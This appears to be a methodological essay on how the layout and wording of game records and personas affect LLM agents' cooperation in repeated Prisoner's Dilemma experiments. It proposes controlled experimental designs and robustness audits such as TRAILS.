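The largest contrasts for Claude and DeepSeek were small. Gemini's largest contrast was more than twice GPT-5.2's, but its runs varied too much for the contrast to be significant, so whether layout matters for Gemini remains unsettled. The test also used only the persona that made GPT-5.2 most cooperative, and only records from the agents' own play. Layout could matter more in a mixed record, where the agent has to find a pattern.

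These results concern only how the record is laid out, not what it contains. Goodyear and colleagues changed the content when they replaced payoffs with regret or left out the other drivers' choices, and so did the researchers behind *The Memory Curse* when they replaced real rounds with invented ones. To tell the two kinds of change apart, one can ask whether an agent that reads and calculates perfectly would have any reason to choose differently:

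| Change to the record | Could a perfect learner's choice change? |
|---|---|
| Leave out the other players' choices | Yes, because evidence is lost |
| Show 80 rounds instead of 2 | Yes, because there is more evidence |
| Replace old rounds with invented ones | Yes, if they suggest a different opponent |
| Add totals that follow from the listed moves | No |
| Turn a table into sentences | No |
| Rename the options | No |

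Adding totals to the record is a borderline case for real models, because an agent that counts badly may play better when given the totals. Otherwise, findings about one kind of change don't carry over to the other. Layout had little effect on GPT-5.2, but a longer record might still change how it plays. Similarly, the large effects in *The Memory Curse* don't show that agents are sensitive to formatting.

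### Amplification

Ye and colleagues also measured whether wording matters more when two agents respond to each other. For each scripted opponent, they took the difference in cooperation between two wordings. S_fixed is the average size of this difference over the four opponents, ignoring its sign, and S_LLM is its size when two copies of the model play each other. The amplification is

A = S_LLM − S_fixed.

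Changing the persona from prose to bullets mattered more when two copies of the same model played each other for GPT-5.2 (A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481), Claude (A = 0.462) and Gemini (A = 0.287). For DeepSeek, it mattered less when two copies played each other (A = 0.013 − 0.101 = −0.088).

Amplification doesn't require learning. Over ten rounds, the two retaliating agents in the invented example average 90.6% cooperation under one wording and 41.6% under the other, so S_LLM is 0.49. Against the four scripted opponents, the same rule gives differences of 36 points each with tit-for-tat and the constant cooperator, 3 points with the random player and 1 point with the constant defector, so S_fixed is 0.19. A is therefore 0.30, although the agents always follow a fixed rule. Part of this amplification comes from the choice of scripted opponents, since a retaliating agent soon defects against a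 constant defector under either wording.

The prompt also described scripted and live opponents differently. It described a scripted opponent as following "a fixed external policy" and a live copy of the agent as "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing". The agents therefore had a reason to play differently against the two even in the first round, before any interaction.

This may explain an odd result with the tabular persona. Switching from prose to the table changed cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by only 1.2 percentage points, but changed it by an average of 59 points against scripted opponents. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that agents with the table earned 2.00 more points per round against the constant cooperator than agents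 with prose. Scores against that opponent can only range from 3 to 5, so in practically every round the agents with the table must have defected and those with prose must have cooperated. It is sensible to exploit a fixed policy and cooperate with a copy, but an experimenter who ran only games between copies would have concluded that the two formats were equivalent.

Neither S_fixed nor S_LLM isolates the effect that passes through the record, because the persona is in the prompt in all ten rounds. To isolate it, an experimenter could swap records before round 10, giving agents with the prose persona the records produced by agents with the bulleted persona, and vice versa. If the prose agents then defected, the record would account for much of the gap. If they kept cooperating, the persona's format would be affecting each choice directly.

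### Replaying the same record

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a test of this kind with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played ten-round games, and in half of the games each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every round. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

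The researchers then took finished games with messages, kept the record fixed, and changed or removed only the latest message. For Granite 3.3 8B, messages had reduced switching by 73.5 points in live games, but the latest message made a difference of less than 1 point when the record was fixed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 83.2 and 12.9 points. Most of the effect therefore seems to build up over the game. However, play in these records had already settled, so removing one message could hardly bring the switching back. Adding a message to records from games without any would be a useful reverse test.

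The games without messages are a good example of agents reacting to the record without learning. A player who picks an option at random with a fixed probability p changes action with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, but Qwen changed action 94.4% of the time. Two tit-for-tat players can also alternate, but only out of step, with one cooperating while the other defects. When both Qwen agents alternated in every round, they usually did so in step, even in a game where one option is better whatever the other player does. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may simply avoid repeating their latest answer, but they did not vary how the past rounds were presented, which would be necessary to test this.

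They also didn't swap the option labels, so A was always the option that gave the better result if both players chose it. Messages raised the share of A choices by 18 to 23 points, depending on the game, and some of that increase could come from a preference for the letter, like the one Sobotka and colleagues found in Llama.

### A two-by-two experiment

A better experiment would vary the evidence and the layout separately. Suppose an experimenter writes 60 records of a Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, with a 90% chance of another round. Each record covers 20 rounds, and the agent's past moves are random, so the record shows how the opponent responds to both options. Cooperation is called A in half of the records and B in the other half.

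The agent sees every record in four forms: as a table or as sentences, and with the rounds in their real order or shuffled. The last round always stays in place, so a rule that looks only at that round gives the same answer for both orders. In the real order, the opponent visibly copies the agent, and cooperating pays. In the shuffled order, the opponent's moves look unrelated to the agent's, and defecting pays. Here are some invented results, as percentages of cooperative answers:

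| | Table | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Real order | 80 | 50 |
| Shuffled | 40 | 30 |

The learning effect is the average difference between real and shuffled records:

[(80 − 40) + (50 − 30)] / 2 = 30 points.

The presentation effect is the average difference between the table and the sentences:

[(80 − 50) + (40 − 30)] / 2 = 20 points.

The interaction is the difference between the learning effects in the two layouts:

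(80 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 20 points.

The order of the rounds affects this agent's choices in both layouts, but only half as much when the record is written in sentences as when it is in a table. An experimenter who tested only real records in a table would have found 80% cooperation with a reciprocating partner, but would not have known that half of that cooperation remains when the record no longer shows evidence of reciprocity.

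An agent that only extends sequences might also react to shuffling. The experimenter should therefore add an opponent against whom defecting is the best choice, such as one that alternates between cooperating and defecting regardless of what the agent does. An agent that learns should then defect whether or not the rounds are shuffled. Comprehension questions like those Fontana and colleagues used would show whether the agent can read both layouts equally well.

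The conditions should also differ only in what is being tested. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), cooperation varied with the language of the prompt, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the agent's objective differently, so the researchers don't attribute the differences to language alone.

With 60 records and one answer for each form, the standard error is about 6 points for the learning effect and 12 for the interaction, if the four answers are independent. The 95% interval for the interaction then runs from about −3 to 43 points, so this experiment couldn't establish that layout affects how well the agent learns. Asking for 20 answers to each form would reduce the noise in the answers, but the experiment would still have only 60 different records.

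After this test with fixed records, the experimenter should run live games to see whether the effects grow, and count each run as one observation. In the persona experiment by Ye and colleagues, two agents made ten choices each in 30 runs, or 600 choices per condition. GPT-5.2's cooperation fell by 75 points. Treating the choices as independent would give a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. The reported margin, which treats each run as one observation, is about 13 points.

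### Asking for the whole strategy in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma before any game began. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a program, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. The programs received past moves as data, so the wording and layout of a prompt couldn't affect their choices during the game. Anyone can also read the code to see whether a program estimates anything about the opponent. Many of the programs looked for simple patterns in the opponent's moves.

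Wording still affects what the model writes. The researchers asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, with 25 of each from every model and prompt. The default prompt explained the game. A second prompt also made the model criticize and rewrite its strategy, and a third first presented the game as a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation. The table gives the average points per round that GPT-4o's programs earned against its aggressive programs:

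| Prompt | Aggressive program | Cooperative program |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Criticize and rewrite | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| Realistic situation | 1.65 | 2.08 |

Whether aggression scores better against an aggressive opponent therefore depends on the prompt. The researchers also simulated populations in which higher-scoring players tended to replace others. Populations that started two-thirds aggressive became entirely aggressive in 66% of simulations with the default prompt, 49% with the second and 35% with the third.

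*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the same group, used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three social dilemmas for larger groups. The prompts described each attitude with four synonyms, such as "selfish" and "opportunistic", so that no single word would decide the result. The researchers then tested all 9,216 programs on every possible record of up to six rounds in a group of four. A program in such a group receives only the number of other players who cooperated in each round, from 0 to 3, so there are 4ʳ possible records after r rounds and 1 + 4 + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 records in total. The same test would take far more computation with a model that has to read each record as text.

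A model may not play the way its own program does, though. Even when the prompt disguised the game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to recognize its structure and drew on strategies from game theory. The method therefore tests a model's knowledge of good strategies more than its ability to learn from a record. To measure how much the model and its program differ, researchers could show the model some of the same records as text and compare their choices.

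### The audit card

Ye and colleagues propose a standard way to check and report how much a result depends on choices like these. Their taxonomy, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), separates changes to the simulated system, such as the model or the number of rounds it remembers, from changes to how the prompt represents that system. An accompanying audit card has five steps. The researcher states the claim, decides which changes to the setup should matter for it, and fixes in advance which changes to test and how much variation would still be consistent with the claim. After the experiment, they report the results and limit the claim to what the results support.

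A claim is "robust" if it holds under every change tested, "scope-limited" if it holds only under some of the conditions that ought to matter, "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on something that shouldn't matter, and "inconclusive" if the evidence is too thin or imprecise. Ye and colleagues judge the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably to be implementation-sensitive because it depends on the persona's format. They don't say whether the claim holds despite the 6.2-point effect of the record's layout, because that depends on a tolerance they did not specify.

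Passing such an audit supports a claim of learning only if the audit tests the learning effect itself. An agent that always defects would easily pass an audit that tested only whether its behaviour is stable. The earlier paper by Ye and colleagues recommends checking the persona and the description of the game before the layout of the record when the claim is about stable cooperation, but the layout should be among the first things checked when the claim is about learning from past rounds.

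Suppose the experimenter in the two-by-two example had required a learning effect of at least 10 points in each layout. With the table, the effect is 40 points (95% interval 24 to 56), which passes. With sentences, it is 20 points (95% interval 3 to 37), which is inconclusive. If 240 records gave the same percentages, the interval for sentences would narrow to between 11 and 29 points, and the claim would pass. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that full audits can be expensive, but an audit with 240 records would take 960 answers, fewer than the 1,200 choices in their live comparison of two personas for a single model.
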